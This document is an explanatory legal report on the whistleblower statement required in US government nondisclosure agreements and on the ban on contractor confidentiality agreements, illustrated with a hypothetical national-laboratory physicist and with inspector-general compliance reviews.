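The justices also vacated Gasch's ruling, which removed its legal force, and told him to address the questions in a different order. He first had to decide whether a live dispute remained and whether a court order was a suitable remedy, and then whether he could read the rider and the forms as compatible. He was to decide the constitutional question only if he could not.

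In October 1989, the D.C. Circuit returned the unions' cases to Judge Gasch in *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Garfinkel* (1989). By 1 March 1990, only one of the original plaintiffs in the diplomats' case was still pursuing it, on a single legal theory (Gasch 1990, *American Foreign Service Ass'n v. Garfinkel*). The Supreme Court has not returned to the constitutional question. The 1988 ruling is not proof that the rider is invalid, because the Supreme Court vacated that ruling and Congress has since replaced the text it addressed.

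Later in 1989, Congress rewrote the rider to list what an agreement must contain instead of what it must not do. This avoided much of the constitutional difficulty, because an agreement that merely acknowledges existing statutes and executive orders does not limit the President's powers any further than those laws already did. It also made the rider far easier to check, since anyone can look for the two required sentences without needing a lawyer to decide whether a form "interferes with" Congress's rights.

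### Which version applies in 2026 and 2027

For some years the statement named the relevant laws. A House version for fiscal 2001, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treasury and General Government Appropriations Act, 2001* (2000), cited the classification order then in force, the statutes on disclosures to Congress, the Whistleblower Protection Act and the main secrecy offences. The current wording describes the laws by subject instead of by title, so it doesn't go out of date when a President replaces an executive order, but signers have less to help them find the laws.

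Section 743 also covers older agreements. Under subsection (b), an agency may keep enforcing an agreement that met the requirements in force when the person signed it, so an old SF 312 with the list of named laws is still valid. Subsection (c) applies only to agreements signed during fiscal 2014, which must contain "substantially similar language". Congress allowed an approximation only for that year, which suggests that a paraphrase is not enough in others.

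The rider expires with the appropriations it governs, so Congress has to pass it again each year. The phrase "any other Act" extends it to other agencies' money but not to later years. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 under a stopgap bill. CBS News' *Congress passes funding bill to avoid October shutdown, pushing fight past midterms* (2026) reported the bill's passage. Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) reported that it would run until 11 December and that the President was expected to sign it. Stopgap bills ordinarily continue the previous year's funding and its conditions, including riders. Section 743 is therefore very probably in force until 11 December 2026. Whether it applies after that depends on the next spending law.

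Anyone checking later should search the new law for the phrase "nondisclosure policy, form, or agreement" rather than for a section number, because the number changes. The rider was section 630 for fiscal 1988, section 619 for fiscal 1989, section 622 in the House version for fiscal 2001 and section 743 for fiscal 2026. In the fiscal 2015 appropriations act, section 743 was the contractor confidentiality ban, which is section 742 in the 2026 Act. A memo that cites "section 743" without a year could therefore mean either rule, and the two rules apply to different agreements.

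### What the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act added

The WPEA, which took effect on 27 December 2012, made the requirement permanent, so the statement would still be compulsory in most of the government if Congress left out the rider one year. The Act does this through two provisions that work differently.

One, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13) in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, makes it a prohibited personnel practice to implement or enforce an agreement without the statement. Prohibited personnel practices are abuses, such as nepotism and retaliation, that federal managers may not commit against staff or job applicants. An employee can complain about one to the Office of Special Counsel, which can seek to have the action reversed and the manager disciplined. The provision thus gave federal employees a complaint procedure, which the rider lacks. The Office's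 *Nondisclosure Forms, Policies & Agreements* explains that section 2302(b)(13) binds officials with authority to take or influence personnel actions.

The other is section 115 of the WPEA, which the Code prints as a note. It requires the statement in SF 312, Form 4414 and any other nondisclosure agreement "of the Government". An agreement without the statement is unenforceable only "to the extent" that it is inconsistent with the statement, which is a narrower consequence than the rider's. Suppose a form without the statement forbids the signer to reveal a warhead design to the public or to speak to an inspector general. Under section 115, the ban on speaking to the inspector general is unenforceable, but the ban on revealing the design can still be enforced because it is consistent with the statement. Under the rider, the agency may not spend money enforcing either ban.

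| | Anti-gag rider | 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13) | WPEA section 115(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Spending by any agency with appropriated funds | Officials of covered agencies, in dealing with federal employees and applicants | Nondisclosure agreements "of the Government" |
| If the statement is missing | The agency may not spend money on any of the agreement | The official commits a prohibited personnel practice | The parts inconsistent with the statement are unenforceable |
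| Complaint procedure | None | Office of Special Counsel | None |
| Duration | Congress must renew it | Permanent | Permanent |

Millions of people had signed agreements before 2012, and Congress did not make agencies collect new signatures. If an older agreement lacks the statement, the agency may still enforce it against a current employee after notifying that person of the statement. To enforce one against a former employee, the agency only has to post the statement on its website with a list of the controlling orders and statutes. Agencies that use nondisclosure agreements must post both anyway, and the list supplies some of the detail that the statement lost when Congress removed the named laws.

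The website rule is convenient for agencies but protects retired scientists poorly, because they have no reason to look at a former employer's legal notices. It also differs from subsection (b) of the rider, under which an agreement need only have met the requirements in force when it was signed. No requirement existed when someone signed SF 189 in 1985, so the rider permits enforcement of that form without further steps, while the WPEA requires notice or posting.

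The WPEA also led to the 2013 version of SF 312. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2013), a notice dated 19 August, announced that the statement would become section 10 of the form and that the existing section 10 would become section 11. The 2013 version therefore contains both styles, with the general statement in one paragraph and the named laws in the next. For drafting an agreement, the statute is a better source for the wording than the published notice, where a stray passage about the Intelligence Identities Protection Act interrupts the statement halfway through item 3.

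### The later addition of the Office of Special Counsel

The 2012 statement mentioned reports to an inspector general but not to the Office of Special Counsel, even though Congress had given that office the job of enforcing the rule. A 1 January 2021 amendment added "or the Office of Special Counsel" to 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13), and the rider for fiscal 2026 has the same words. Section 115, as printed in the Code, still has the 2012 wording, so two versions of the statement are now in permanent law.

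The gap affects people who signed the 2013 version of SF 312 after the amendment but before the government revised the form in 2023, though it probably gives them only a weak argument. Read strictly, their form lacks the exact statement that 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13) requires, and the WPEA's allowance for older agreements does not help the agency because it covers agreements only up to December 2012. But the form contains the wording that section 115 prescribes for it, and item 4 preserves "any other whistleblower protection", which includes the right to approach the Office of Special Counsel.

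The National Security Agency (NSA) Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) found that both SF 312 and Form 4414 contain the most current wording. The inspector general did not count the missing reference to the Office of Special Counsel as a defect in the agency's own agreements, reasoning that the Special Counsel has no jurisdiction over disclosures of foreign intelligence or counterintelligence information. That is a sensible view of the practical harm, but the rider requires the reference and makes no exception for agencies that the Special Counsel cannot investigate.

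The 2021 amendment's second and larger change made it a prohibited personnel practice for officials to enforce any agreement that restricts an employee from disclosing wrongdoing to Congress, the Special Counsel, an inspector general or another internal investigator, whether or not the agreement includes the statement. Previously, an agency could in principle satisfy 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13) by including the statement in an agreement that also barred such disclosures. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Strongly Enforces the Prohibition Against Employee Gag Orders That Chill Whistleblowing* (2024) tells agencies that agreements must inform employees of their overriding right to communicate with Congress, inspectors general and the office itself.

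### Who falls outside the Act but inside the rider

The definition of "agency" that applies to 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13) excludes much of the intelligence community: the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The President can exclude other bodies whose main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The provision also doesn't cover GAO or political appointees in policy-making positions at any agency.

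The office that issues SF 312 is therefore exempt from the personnel rule on what the form must contain. A separate statute protects FBI employees from retaliation, but its list of forbidden actions omits the one about nondisclosure agreements.

The rider has no such exclusions because it applies to the use of appropriated funds. The NSA's inspector general concluded that 5 U.S.C. 2302 does not apply to the agency by its terms but that section 743 does, and held the agency to the required statement on that basis. Section 115 may also apply, because it covers every nondisclosure agreement "of the Government" and does not use the narrower definition of an agency. An intelligence employee could plausibly argue that it does, but without official support, since the inspector general did not rely on it.

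### Laboratory contractor staff who sign a government form

Pruitt works for Triad, which puts her in an awkward position under all three rules.

The personnel rule, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13), protects employees in, and applicants for, covered positions in federal agencies. She works for a private company, so she could not bring a complaint under it if a Department of Energy official enforced a defective agreement against her, though a federal chemist at NETL who signed an identical copy could.

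Section 115 is more useful to her because SF 312 is a government agreement no matter who signs it, and the section mentions the form by name. If her copy lacked the required statement, she could argue that any part of the agreement inconsistent with that statement was unenforceable. She would have to make that argument in a proceeding the government had started, such as a lawsuit for her royalties.

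The rider also names SF 312 without limiting who signs it. The NSA's inspector general reads the rider more narrowly, as covering only agreements signed by employees or officers of the United States, and the statement's reference to "employee" rights gives that reading some support. But the rider makes an exception for people who work in intelligence and are not government employees, which Congress would not have needed if the requirement never applied to non-employees. A contractor's physicist who does no intelligence work therefore has the better argument that her form must contain the statement. The inspector general was considering an intelligence agency, where the exception would cover nearly every non-employee anyway.

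The disagreement has no practical effect on SF 312, because federal and contractor staff sign the same form and it contains the statement. The disagreement could matter for the smaller agreements that a department writes for a particular project, test or database.

The exception applies to a nondisclosure agreement for "a person connected with the conduct of an intelligence or intelligence-related activity" who is not a government employee or officer. The agency may write terms suited to the activity instead of using the standard statement. The agreement must still forbid disclosure of classified information without specific authorisation, and make clear that it does not stop signers from giving Congress, or an authorised official at the Department of Justice or another executive agency, information "essential to reporting a substantial violation of law".

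That is much less than the standard statement preserves. It covers only substantial violations of law, not waste, mismanagement or danger to the public. The disclosure must also be essential to the report, so any extra detail the person included could be disputed. The version in section 115(b) of the WPEA also requires disclosures to be consistent with protecting intelligence sources and methods, which the rider does not.

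Pruitt's plutonium measurements are for weapon design, so on an ordinary reading the exception does not apply to her. It could apply to a colleague at Los Alamos who estimates the yield of foreign weapons for an intelligence agency. The rider does not define "intelligence-related", so an agency could try to apply the exception to a scientist who occasionally advises on such estimates. If Pruitt joins a project that uses sensitive compartmented information and signs the standard Form 4414, she still gets the full statement, because the exception only allows agencies to write a different form. She should look more carefully if someone gives her an unfamiliar agreement with an intelligence agency's name at the top.

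The required statement may also preserve fewer rights for a contractor employee than for a federal employee, even though the wording is the same. It preserves only the rights that other laws give the person signing, and different laws protect contractor employees and civil servants.

### A checklist and two sample clauses

The following checks work for any agreement that a signer believes comes from the government.

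1. Find out who issued it. If the laboratory's operator wrote it for its own staff, the contractor confidentiality ban is the rule to apply, with a different test.
2. Find the date of signature. An agreement from before 27 December 2012 may lack the current statement and still be enforceable, if the agency has given notice or posted the statement online.
3. Find out whether the signer is a non-employee doing intelligence work. If so, the agency may have used tailored terms, and the agreement needs only the shorter assurance about reporting substantial violations of law.
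4. Compare the statement with the statute word by word. It should have both sentences and all four numbered items, and in a recent agreement item 3 should mention the Office of Special Counsel.
5. Read everything else for clauses that require permission, or advance notice to a manager, before the signer contacts Congress, an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel.

Suppose that in November 2026 the Department of Energy asks Pruitt and a federal colleague to sign an extra agreement for access to a database of weapon test results. The project has nothing to do with intelligence. The department has prepared two drafts that differ only in paragraph 6.

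In the first draft, paragraph 6 reproduces both sentences of the statement word for word from section 743. In the second draft, paragraph 6 reads: "Nothing in this agreement prevents the signer from reporting a crime to the department's Inspector General. The signer must obtain the programme manager's written approval before discussing the database with anyone else, including Members of Congress and their staff."

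| Check | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Department of Energy, so the statement is required | Same |
| Date | November 2026, so the current wording applies | Same |
| Intelligence exception | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Statement | Complete | Missing; the first sentence is a paraphrase that covers only crimes and only one recipient |
| Other restrictions | None | Approval needed before speaking to Congress or the Office of Special Counsel |

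The first draft passes, but the second fails the last two checks. Adding the required statement would fix only one of those failures, because the approval rule would still restrict the federal colleague from reporting wrongdoing to Congress. Since 2021, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13) has prohibited such a restriction regardless of what else the agreement contains.

If they both sign the second draft anyway, the department can't legally spend appropriated money to implement or enforce it. The colleague can complain to the Office of Special Counsel. Pruitt can ask the department in writing for a corrected form and keep a copy of the request. If anyone tries to hold her to the approval rule, she can rely on section 115. She still can't talk freely about the test results, because her SF 312 and the Atomic Energy Act protect them whatever happens to the database agreement.

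## Checking the laboratory contractor's own confidentiality agreements

Joan Pruitt's SF 312 is an agreement with the government, but Triad has its own confidentiality agreements. A laboratory operator may put confidentiality terms in the employment agreement or in a separate agreement on proprietary information, meaning business and technical secrets that belong to the company or its partners. It may also ask employees to sign confidentiality terms before an interview in an internal investigation or as part of a settlement.

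Triad's own confidentiality agreements do not need the required statement, because they are not government agreements. The statement in Pruitt's SF 312 does not apply to them, because it qualifies only that form. A Triad agreement falls under the contractor confidentiality ban if it prohibits or restricts staff reports of fraud, waste or abuse to federal investigators.

### The KBR statements

Congress passed the ban in December 2014, at the end of a year of bad publicity for KBR, a large engineering contractor once part of Halliburton. In February, *Lawsuit brings to light secrecy statements required by KBR* (Higham, 2014), in the Washington Post, described a whistleblower's complaint. It alleged that KBR made employees who wanted to report fraud sign statements barring them from discussing their allegations with anyone, including government investigators. In November, senior Democrats in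 both houses of Congress questioned KBR about the statements, the Washington Times (2014) reported. The ban became law less than four weeks later, in words very close to the Post's description of the statements.

Lawyers for Harry Barko, a former KBR employee, had sent a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities markets. On 1 April 2015, the SEC announced a case against KBR, its first against any company over the wording of confidentiality agreements, in *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015). KBR had warned witnesses in some internal investigations, in a form, that they could be disciplined or dismissed for discussing the matter with outsiders without the law department's approval. This broke SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits any action to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to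 the SEC.

The SEC charged KBR over the wording alone and knew of no case in which KBR had actually stopped someone from contacting the agency. KBR paid $130,000 without admitting or denying the charges, and added a passage telling employees that they could report to federal agencies without the company's approval.

Lawyers for employers were unhappy. KBR had used the form since before the rule existed, and WilmerHale's *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* complained that companies no longer knew how to tell staff to protect confidential and legally privileged information. That is a real difficulty when an employee wants to hand over a company lawyer's interview notes, but less of a problem for the form itself, which KBR corrected with a short addition.

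Rule 21F-17 protects only reports to the SEC about securities, so it would seldom help a weapons physicist who thinks her employer is overcharging the Department of Energy. The contractor confidentiality ban was written for reports about problems like overcharging.

### From section 743 to a contract clause

The ban first appeared as section 743 of the *Consolidated and Further Continuing Appropriations Act, 2015*, and Congress has kept renewing it. Like the anti-gag rider, it works by restricting spending. No agency may use appropriated funds for a contract, grant or cooperative agreement with an entity that requires staff "seeking to report fraud, waste, or abuse" to sign confidentiality agreements that prohibit or restrict lawful reporting. The ban covers only reports to "a designated investigative or law enforcement representative" of a federal agency who is authorised to receive them.

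The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook, turns the limit on what agencies may spend into contract terms. The limit alone does not oblige Triad to do anything. Agencies used temporary wording from February 2015 and proposed a permanent rule in January 2016. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Contractor Employee Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2017) brought that rule into force on 19 January 2017.

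The first obligation comes with the bid. Under provision 52.203-18, by submitting an offer, a company represents that it will not require its staff or subcontractors to sign or comply with a prohibited agreement. It does not have to sign a separate certificate, and the contracting officer may rely on this representation unless there is reason to doubt it. The 2016 Federal Register proposal would have required bidders to represent that they "do not" require such agreements. One commenter objected that companies would have to find and read every agreement they already had, and the representation in the final rule covers only what a company will require in the future.

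Once the company wins the contract, clause 52.203-19 applies. The contractor must not require anyone to "sign or comply with" a prohibited agreement, so either issuing a new one or enforcing an old one would breach its federal contract. It must also notify current employees and subcontractors (an email is enough) that any conflicting restrictions in their agreements are no longer in effect. Former employees get no notice, so someone who left Los Alamos before the clause applied may still feel bound by an old restriction that the contractor can no longer enforce without breaching its contract.

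The contractor must put the same terms in its subcontracts. The government cannot spend appropriated money on the contract if it decides that the contractor is not complying.

The 2017 rule defines the agreements it covers as written statements that a contractor requires its employees or subcontractors to sign about nondisclosure of "contractor information". Two exclusions matter at a laboratory:

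- **Agreements arising out of civil litigation.** If Pruitt sues Triad and settles, the ban doesn't apply to the secrecy terms. A severance agreement with no lawsuit behind it has no such exemption, although Triad might argue that she signed it by choice.
- **Agreements signed at a federal agency's behest.** If the Department of Energy asks Triad to collect signatures for access to a database, the ban doesn't apply, even if the form has Triad's name at the top. Pruitt should check that form as a government agreement.

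Section 743 exempts SF 312, Form 4414 and other government forms on classified information, so Triad can require Pruitt to sign SF 312 without breaking the ban. The exemption does her little harm, because SF 312 has the required statement.

The rule is otherwise broad. It protects all of a contractor's employees, including those who do no government work, because they may learn of fraud on a government contract. It also applies to small purchases and commercial products, so a company that sells standard software to an agency has to comply. Industry asked for an exception, but officials refused because about 90 percent of federal awards in fiscal 2015 were below the small-purchase threshold.

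The rule is narrower than the statute in one way, because it covers only waste, fraud or abuse related to the performance of a government contract. That makes little difference at Los Alamos, because Triad exists to perform its government contract.

Contractors also asked for approved wording. The officials declined to prescribe any but endorsed a sentence one commenter had suggested. In substance, it provides that nothing in the company's confidentiality terms prohibits or restricts staff from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to a designated federal investigator. Pruitt should look for a similar sentence in anything Triad asks her to sign.

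### The rewritten regulation and the laboratory contracts

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR. The new text of Part 3, which includes the ban, came out that September, according to *FAR Council Issues Changes to 4 Parts of Acquisition Regulation* (Edwards, 2025). Agencies adopted the new text through temporary departures from the old regulation while formal rulemaking went ahead.

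*FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text, keeps the ban at 3.909 and still refers to 52.203-18 and 52.203-19. Most of the edits only simplify the language, but one removes a possible loophole. Section 743 refers to staff "seeking to report" wrongdoing, which someone could read as covering only people who had already decided to report when they signed. On that reading, the ban would not cover an agreement that every new employee signs on the first day. The 2017 contract clause dropped "seeking to report" from the contractor's duty, and the rewrite now drops it from the FAR's statement of the ban.

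The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, proposed making the new Part 3 permanent on 23 June 2026. Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) describes the changes to that part as mainly stylistic, and Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* confirms that the proposal keeps the whistleblower protections. The council is also considering renumbering every clause so that its number starts with 52.4 instead of 52.2. The overhaul was still unfinished on 1 October, when Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) reported that Kevin Rhodes had agreed to stay on in a limited role to help with it. Until the numbers are final, the safest way to find the clause is by its title, "Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements".

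The FAR requires contracting officers at all agencies, including the Department of Energy, to put clause 52.203-19 in every contract except personal services contracts with individuals. They must also add it to existing contracts before committing money from fiscal 2015 or later, so a laboratory contract already running in 2015 should have been modified to include it. Clauses are normally in Section I of a federal contract, and the version there binds the operator even if the FAR's wording has since changed.

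### What the State Department's inspector general found

Contractors have to promise not to use prohibited confidentiality agreements, but hardly anyone checks whether they comply. The best evidence on what their agreements contain comes from the State Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) and covers diplomatic contractors rather than laboratory contractors.

For a report released in March 2015, the OIG sent five questions to the 30 companies with the largest State Department contracts in 2012 and collected their policies and handbooks. According to Government Executive's *Are State Department Contractors Shortchanging Whistleblowers?* (2015), all 30 had some form of confidentiality agreement and none reported ever enforcing one, though the OIG did not verify the answers. The OIG concluded that none of the agreements was overly restrictive, according to The National Law Review's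 *Department of State Inspector General Issues Report on Contractor Confidentiality Provisions* (2015).

Even so, Federal Contracts Report's *Are Your Policies Inadvertently Discouraging Reporting of Fraud Waste or Abuse* noted that 13 of the 30 companies had policies or agreements that might discourage staff from reporting. Some required employees to notify the company if a government auditor contacted them. Others had non-disparagement clauses, which are promises not to criticise the employer. The OIG accepted that both could have legitimate purposes. A company needs to know about an audit so that it can produce the right records, but an employee who has secretly reported the company to the auditor can't give that notice without exposing themselves.

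The State Department OIG's *Review of the Use of Confidentiality Agreements by Department of State Contractors* recommended sending contractors a list of best practices, a hotline poster and a link to a video on whistleblowing. All three recommendations have since been carried out, but none required a company to change its agreements.

Three years later the OIG was much stricter. Its *Management Assistance Report* (2018) examined the staff agreement of MSA Security, which ran the department's Canine Validation Center in Virginia. The agreement was a standard lifetime promise not to disclose company information to outsiders, and it didn't mention investigators. The OIG found that this omission made the agreement unlawful, because in its view a valid agreement must "specifically" allow employees to report fraud, waste or abuse to government officials.

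The OIG's reading of Section 743 is the better one, because a promise to tell no one includes a promise not to tell an inspector general, and an employee who takes it literally will keep quiet. A contractor could argue instead that leaving out an exception doesn't restrict reporting, since Section 743 doesn't expressly require one. If other inspectors general agree with the OIG, any laboratory agreement with a blanket secrecy clause and no exception breaks the ban, even if the clause looks ordinary.

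The OIG also warned that the department risked violating the Anti-Deficiency Act, which prohibits agencies from spending more than Congress has made available. Since no money was available for a contract with a company using a prohibited agreement, any payment to MSA would exceed that limit. The OIG recommended that the department order MSA to withdraw or amend the agreement and notify its staff, and that the department terminate the contract if MSA did not do so promptly. The contracting office agreed to write to MSA and allow it 60 days.

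The threat to stop paying is hard to believe at a weapons laboratory, because the Department of Energy can't close Los Alamos over a paragraph in an employment agreement. But the department can order the same correction, and an operator would have little reason to resist.

### Reports the ban does not protect

The ban covers far fewer recipients than the required statement in a government agreement. It protects reports to an agency's inspector general, which is the example in the FAR, and to other federal investigators or law enforcement officers authorised to receive them. When a commenter on the 2017 rule asked about Congress, officials replied that the statute "does not address disclosure to Congress" and that other laws did. They also explained that the phrase about authorised recipients was meant to exclude disclosures to anyone else from protection.

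The ban therefore doesn't cover reports to a journalist, or even to a colleague who works on the same project and has noticed the same false invoices. It also doesn't cover reports to Pruitt's manager at Triad, who is not a federal investigator. A Department of Energy official who supervises the contract probably isn't a federal investigator either, although many employees would think of reporting to that person first.

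Some of these gaps matter less because a separate law on retaliation against contractor staff, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects certain disclosures to Congress, contract supervisors and some company managers, and no agreement can waive those rights. But a Triad agreement could comply with the ban and still lead Pruitt to think she may speak only to the inspector general.

Whether the ban applies also depends on what the employee reports. The FAR does not define "fraud, waste, or abuse," and the phrase does not obviously include a safety hazard. If Pruitt finds that a glovebox for handling plutonium leaks, she would do better to rely on 41 U.S.C. 4712, which expressly covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. If the laboratory had billed the department for glovebox repairs that nobody made, that would be fraud, and the ban would clearly apply.

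### Three sample clauses

Suppose Triad gave Pruitt three agreements during her career. The first two clauses below are adapted from the MSA and KBR agreements, and the third is invented. None comes from a real laboratory.

| Agreement | Clause | Result under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary information, signed on her first day | She will never disclose confidential company information "to the public or to any individual, firm or corporation", except as her job requires | Fails |
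| Statement before an internal investigation interview | She may not discuss the interview or its subject without the law department's approval, and may be dismissed if she does | Fails |
| Severance agreement, with no lawsuit | She may report fraud, waste or abuse to any federal investigator without notice or approval, but may not speak to Congress or the press about the laboratory, or criticise Triad | Passes |

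On the OIG's reading, the first clause fails because it has no exception for investigators. Triad could fix it by adding the sentence that officials endorsed in 2017.

The second clause fails even if the law department would always give permission, because Pruitt would have to tell the company's lawyers that she wanted to talk to an investigator, possibly about the people who employ those lawyers. Triad may still ask her to keep the interview confidential from colleagues and the public, as long as it makes clear that she can go to federal investigators without permission.

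The third clause passes because it lets her report to investigators, which is all the ban requires. The restriction on communicating with Congress can still be challenged, since a severance agreement cannot waive her rights under 41 U.S.C. 4712. The promise not to criticise Triad is harder to challenge under the ban, because the ban covers agreements about nondisclosure and criticism need not disclose anything. If Triad tried to use that promise against a report to the inspector general, the exception in the same clause would protect her.

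The ban gives Pruitt no complaint procedure and does not expressly void an agreement that violates it. She can ask Triad in writing for a corrected version, citing clause 52.203-19. If Triad refuses, she can send the agreement to the Department of Energy's inspector general or to its contracting officer, who is not allowed to rely on Triad's representation once there is reason to question it.

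## How well agencies comply, and the 2026 proposal for a government-wide agreement

An agency only has to copy a required two-sentence statement into each of its nondisclosure agreements, but until recently hardly anyone checked whether agencies did. The Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the rule, depends largely on complaints from federal employees. By January 2017, four years after the WPEA took effect, it had obtained 33 corrective actions over nondisclosure policies and agreements, or about eight a year across the government. The number was probably low because employees did not know enough about the law to complain, rather than because agencies were mostly following it, since inspectors general have since searched agencies' files and found many defective documents.

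Many of those searches followed a March 2024 request from Senator Charles Grassley, who asked all inspectors general to confirm that the agencies they oversee were including the statement. Grassley was a plaintiff in the 1988 lawsuit over the first anti-gag rider. No equivalent review of the Department of Energy appears to be public, which is a large gap for national laboratory staff. The closest evidence comes from two nuclear agencies that share an inspector general.

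### Two nuclear agencies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* found that the commission had not told employees hired before the WPEA about their rights, although the law required it to. Some of its agreements with other federal agencies and its own security acknowledgement, Form 176A, lacked the act's statement on whistleblower rights.

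The commission fixed all of this, but slowly. In December 2024 it emailed 1,379 employees about their rights, and in April 2025 it told its offices to have lawyers clear every NDA before using it. Staff asked for a revision of Form 176A on 21 November 2024, but the commission did not post the corrected version, with the statement added, until 30 December 2025, 13 months later.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is closer to the laboratories, because its staff oversee safety at the Department of Energy's defence nuclear sites. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's Use of Anti-gag Clauses* (2024) covered the five NDAs the board had issued since April 2019 and the 90 copies of SF 312 its staff had signed in the same five years. The board passed because all five NDAs had the statement and it had told the SF 312 signers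 about their rights, either when they signed or later through training and messages.

Its earlier record was worse. In June and July 2015, board members made staff who attended or observed two closed meetings sign NDAs about them, although such meetings were part of the staff's regular work. The agreements lacked the required statement. For one July meeting, board members told staff to sign the day after, when everyone had already heard the information. The agreements put different obligations on participants and observers. Staff noticed that the wording stopped them from discussing sensitive information with board members and colleagues but not with people outside the board. When staff asked for a justification, the board members cited only their statutory authority.

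The board may call a closed meeting when it decides that a condition at a nuclear site threatens public health and safety. Staff who attend may therefore know about the kind of danger that whistleblower law protects them for reporting.

The board's lawyers did not know whether their office had reviewed the 2015 agreements. They told the evaluators that a standard policy was unnecessary because the board used NDAs infrequently and for varied purposes. The board had no tracking system either, so it could not find some agreements or easily identify the people who had signed defective ones.

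The NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended writing to each of those people, in line with guidance from the Office of Special Counsel that an agency can cure a defective agreement by emailing its employees. An email would inform them, but it probably would not make a 2015 agreement enforceable. The WPEA allows later notice only for agreements from before the Act took effect, and the anti-gag rider makes no exception for agreements that were defective when signed.

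The evaluators also recommended written criteria for when to use an NDA. In 2023 the board had required one for a hiring decision, apparently for the first time, and it dropped the practice in July 2024. Some staff took such agreements as a sign of distrust. The evaluators worried that an extra agreement covering information the law already protects can leave employees unsure of their duties.

### The Justice Department and the National Security Agency

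The Justice Department did much worse than the safety board. For the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Nondisclosure Policies, Forms, and Agreements* (2025), auditors asked eight parts of the department, including the FBI and the Bureau of Prisons, for their nondisclosure documents in use on 3 May 2024. The eight produced 89 documents that they thought might need the statement. Three contained the complete current version, 19 had an earlier version without the 2021 reference to the Office of Special Counsel, and the other 67 had neither.

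The figure of three out of 89 probably makes the department's compliance look worse than it was, because the FBI misunderstood the request and sent some documents that did not need the statement. But the auditors also found several more documents that officials agreed they had to correct, and did not examine settlement agreements with employees.

The auditors did not believe anyone had left the statement out on purpose. Officials were unfamiliar with the requirement, and the WPEA does not define a nondisclosure policy, form or agreement, so each office had to decide what to look for. The FBI ran a keyword search. The office that runs the immigration courts went through email and paper files, and the Marshals Service searched division by division because it had no central database. Offices corrected 14 documents during the review. In September 2025 the department agreed to write guidance on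 which documents the requirement covers and to have its components update those documents.

After an inquiry from Grassley, the inspector general's whistleblower coordinator had earlier warned the NSA and Congress about possible violations. The coordinator checked again and found that the agency had not made the necessary changes. The inspector general's office began a formal evaluation, with fieldwork from August 2025 to February 2026.

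The NSA could not give its Office of the Inspector General a list of the agency's NDAs, so the office searched agency repositories for words such as "nondisclosure". It found five agreements that the agency had written. None had the full current statement. The Security Agreement, which new employees sign, had some language on whistleblower protections. The other four had no such language, and were for test proctors, people who test systems or certify test materials, and members of an advisory board. The search also found five documents that implied a duty of secrecy but were not titled as NDAs, and those lacked the statement too.

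The agency's electronic forms had the same problem. To get access to certain compartmented information, people at the NSA read and acknowledge a short brief on screen, and under agency policy that acknowledgement serves as an NDA. Individual offices write the briefs from a template, which did not contain the statement. During interviews, two officials opened their own briefs and found it missing there too. The agency trains employees every year on how to report wrongdoing, so the people who acknowledged these briefs had another way to learn their rights.

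The agency accepted all three recommendations: to make someone responsible, set up a process for new agreements and revise the existing ones. But the evaluators had excluded agreements written only for non-employees. If the NSA has separate forms for its contractors, who are in the same position as Joan Pruitt, the evaluators did not check them.

### Where the defects are

These reviews found few problems with SF 312 and Form 4414. Most of the defects were in forms that individual offices had written for a particular purpose, such as a meeting, a test or a database, often without showing them to a lawyer. Agencies had no central list of these forms, so they could not reliably find them all when Congress changed the wording in 2021. The reviews probably understate the problem because inspectors general can only read the documents that somebody finds.

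Pruitt should therefore spend less time on SF 312 than on any short acknowledgement she has to accept before opening a file or joining a meeting. The law covers any nondisclosure "policy, form, or agreement", whatever its title, and a policy doesn't need a signature line. The question of unsigned policies came up at her own department in 2017, when posters warning staff against leaks drew a complaint. A poster isn't a contract, but employees who see one regularly may still conclude that reporting to an inspector general counts as leaking.

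### The May 2026 draft

While agencies were still finding their old NDAs, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the civil service, proposed a new one for the whole government. Its notice, *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement*, published on 27 May 2026, gave the public 30 days to comment on a draft.

The draft protected "Confidential Government Information", which OPM defined as "all non-public, confidential, or proprietary information". This included, but was not limited to, information on internal agency operations, personnel matters and procurement, and material from before a decision was final. The definition in the notice ended with the qualification that the material "should not be disclosed under applicable law". The more natural reading is that those words apply only to the last item in the list, in which case the draft covered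 nearly everything an agency had not published. If they apply to the whole definition, it covered only what other laws already protect.

Each agency could choose whether to use the form. Agencies that used it would give it to new recruits and current employees, mention it in job advertisements and keep the signed copy in the employee's permanent personnel file. It would not replace SF 312 or any other agreement.

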